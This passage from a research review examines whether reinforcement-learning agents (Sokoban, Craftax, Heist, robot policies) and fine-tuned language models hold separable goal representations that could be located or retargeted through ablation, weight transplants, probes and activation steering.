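Comparing the two sets of 37 channels shows that the path channels matter more for solving levels, and not just because there are more of them. This does not mean the other channels are nearly dispensable, since eight of them mainly mark target positions, and the ablation was not designed to test those eight.

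The researchers set each channel's stored value to zero and then let the network recompute the channel from a single observation. This removes any information the channel had accumulated over several steps, so it is the right test for a long-term plan. But every observation shows where the targets are, so the network can recover their locations immediately.

In the paper's informal notes on individual channels, ablating one channel that responds to targets changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels, which suggests that target information matters a great deal. The notes do not specify the ablation method or whether the agent still solved those levels.

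The target channels seem to represent what the agent sees more than a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from what is visible on the board, then added the agent's future moves as inputs. Adding the moves raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations only from 0.71 to 0.77 for the target channels, compared with 0.21 to 0.66 for the box-movement channels.

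### A search with a fixed kind of target

The Sokoban agent has the kind of internal search that Wentworth's proposal assumes, and the search can use new target positions, since these differ in every level. But no channel seems to represent the goal of putting boxes on targets. That goal is built into the kernels that start paths at boxes and targets and stop them there.

Adding a false target to the network's map would probably attract a box, but it would change only the agent's belief about where the targets are. Making the agent line up its boxes along a wall would be much harder, because the researcher would have to change the rules for where paths start and stop, which are spread over the kernels of many box-movement channels.

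Editing the first two layers might be a shortcut to changing the agent's goal throughout the network. These layers are linear and pass the image to all the channels, so they could be edited to treat another colour as the red that marks targets. However, this would have the same effect as repainting the image, so the agent might only be mistaking floor for targets. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* goes further and describes retargeting as infeasible in this environment.

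The agent does not store its preference for short routes as a separate value either. It seems to favour whichever path connects first, which is normally the shorter one because paths grow by about a square at a time. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for each step, so the network could have learned to score longer paths lower. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with two routes to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When they started the network with both paths drawn except for the last two squares, it chose the longer route. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter route.

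Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal optimization. They regard the path activations as a learned value function, because positive signals from targets and negative signals from obstacles determine which path survives. The network weighs alternative plans, which supports their claim. But an agent can be a mesa-optimizer in this sense without having a separate part that represents its goal.

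These findings may not apply to other designs. Four more networks trained from different starting weights had similar channels and kernels, but all had the same architecture and played the same game. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain some behaviour, such as how the agent decides to leave one box partway, push another and then return to the first. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

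### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. An agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns reward for many achievements. It can use the same skills for different goals, so representing the goal separately from the skills should be more useful here than in Sokoban.

The Craftax study used a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps. The researcher first looked for goals in its activations, using linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate. Steering the agent with the activation probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

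The researcher's conclusion that the agent does not represent explicit goals is a little too strong. In Craftax, the surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious, so probes on the observation would do well whether or not the network also stored a goal. Bush and colleagues could draw a firmer conclusion because the solution to a Sokoban puzzle is less obvious from the board. The failed steering is better evidence for the researcher's conclusion, but the probes may have picked up features of the scene that merely accompany a goal.

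To look for goals in the weights, the researcher next trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with one of 12 new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, gathering coal or placing stone on water. A strong penalty kept changes to the weights small. The researcher then moved the weights that had changed most in each copy into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the copy on its new reward.

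Three further results help to interpret the transplants:

- The weights for hunting zombies overlapped considerably with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills.
- Five runs with the same reward but different random levels changed many of the same weights.
- An agent that received the weights for two rewards at once usually pursued both.

The second result is weaker than it looks because all five runs started from the same agent, and they may have changed the weights that were easiest to adjust in that agent. The other two results are evidence against a single goal setting. If one existed, training on different rewards should have changed the same few weights to different values, even for unrelated goals. Averaging two such settings should then have produced a muddled goal, but when the researcher averaged the weights that two transplants shared, the agent still pursued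 both goals.

The researcher thinks the agent has goal-specific reflexes that a transplant can strengthen, such as a tendency to mine coal when coal is nearby. These reflexes resemble the context-triggered motivations of shard theory. The transplanted weights may still evaluate actions against a goal, and the researcher considers the evidence on this inconclusive.

Ten of the 12 rewards were for tasks that normal training already rewarded the first time the agent completed them, and the other two were for moves that help it explore. None required behaviour foreign to the original agent, so the transplants could not show whether the agent could pursue an arbitrary new target.

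### Skill localization in language models

The Craftax transplants adapted a method from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, who searched for the weights that hold a newly learned skill. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they built a grafted model whose weights are

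γ × fine-tuned weight + (1 − γ) × original weight,

where γ is 1 for the weights in the graft and 0 for all others. Grafts of at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

Grafting differs from the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues, which set the removed weights to zero. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero without retraining, the model lost the skill even when they kept 90% of its weights. The few grafted weights therefore redirect abilities the original model already had, rather than containing the whole skill. A goal transplanted into a game-playing agent may work the same way.

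Panigrahi and colleagues also found that choosing the most-changed weights works poorly for very small grafts, and that learning which weights to choose works much better. The Craftax study chose the most-changed weights and its small transplants still worked, probably because it penalized weight changes. Panigrahi and colleagues found no small grafts that performed well in models fine-tuned with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, until they added a small L1 penalty on weight changes. The small size of the Craftax transplants may therefore be due largely to the penalty, as with the modules in the penalized gridworld policies.

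When Panigrahi and colleagues trained a model on several tasks together, the grafts for different tasks shared almost no weights, though related tasks shared more. The Craftax transplants overlapped in much the same way. But sentiment analysis is a skill and doesn't involve the model pursuing a goal. Since the same method finds skills in one network and apparent goals in another, it cannot by itself show whether it has found a skill or a goal.

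*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 95%. The changed weights were not a random subset. Even 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 350 million weights, too many to identify a goal without further tests.

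### An agent that alternates between two keys

Another researcher tried to encourage a separate goal by switching an agent's reward back and forth. The agent moved around a 4 by 4 grid with a blue key, a purple key, a key of a third colour and a moving obstacle. In one phase, it earned nearly 1 for collecting the blue key and 0.1 for any other. In the next, the purple key earned the higher reward. The observation didn't indicate the phase, so the agent's weights had to change after every switch.

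Early in training, the agent needed more than one phase to learn either task well. Later it relearned each task within a single phase, and its average reward usually peaked between 0.90 and 0.95. All ten training runs gave similar results. The researcher took this as a sign of modularity and guessed that the agent had a modular representation of its goal.

Fast relearning after the preferred key colour switches is weak evidence that this preference is localized in the network, because most of the task stays the same. The agent still has to recognize keys, avoid the obstacle and walk to the target key. If it keeps these skills, it has to relearn only the preferred colour, which can be quick even if that preference is spread across every layer.

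The old preference may also survive the switch. Brown and Young's maze agents kept their first-stage preferences, and a colour or shape that appeared in both stages of training became more attractive to them than if it had appeared only in the second. An agent trained to collect blue keys could keep a weakened preference for blue while it learns to collect purple ones. Switching back to blue would then only require strengthening that preference, not a separate part that holds the goal.

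A better test would compare the weights at the end of several blue and purple phases. If the same few weights changed back and forth each time, the researcher could move them between versions of the agent, then try to set them so that the agent collected the third colour, which was never the valuable one. The researcher planned such experiments, but no published follow-up seems to report a goal module in this agent.

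### Later attempts at retargeting

The Heist agent described in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is easier to redirect. In training it always had to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it could reach a gem. The researcher tested it in a maze without locks, with the three keys and the gem each in its own corridor. Without any edit, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key first 52% of the time. With these edits, it could still find its way through the maze.

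Shifting the activations may have changed the agent's belief instead of its goal. The activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, so adding a constant makes them look like those from later in the game. The agent may go for the green key because its network represents the blue one as already collected. The effect of subtracting a constant is harder to explain this way, and the researcher is unsure why it leads the agent to the red key.

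In a second edit, the researcher selected activations by location, setting them to zero in three of the four corridors. The agent went to the fourth corridor in every test. It still avoided the other three when the researcher moved the objects around, so the activations seem to mark places worth visiting, regardless of what is there.

Probes identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy in a middle layer, while later layers tended to carry more information about which way to move. This looks like a division between choosing a target and navigating to it, but the keys always come in the same order, so the keys still on the screen show which one is next. Probes on the raw observation might therefore do equally well, as in Craftax.

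Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent that could handle grids where it had to reach subgoals first, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals still biased its moves. This fits an agent whose pursuit of a target depends partly on what it sees.

Researchers have also begun to steer robots by changing activations. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a classifier on a robot policy's activations, then adds the classifier's scaled weights to those activations while the robot runs. It also describes work by Mitra and colleagues, who adapt policies by updating only the attention heads relevant to a task. Such edits can be useful whether they change a goal, a belief or a skill, so we can't tell from success at a task which of these they changed.

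*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a method that keeps a robot policy's weights fixed and trains a second policy to edit the first policy's activations. The second policy is trained with a reward for the desired behaviour, so the same method can produce different behaviours with different rewards. At each moment, the second policy scales selected features of the activations and adds to them, by amounts that depend on the state of the robot, its surroundings and its team. Because these edits change from moment to moment, the second policy may supply some of the skill as well as the goal.
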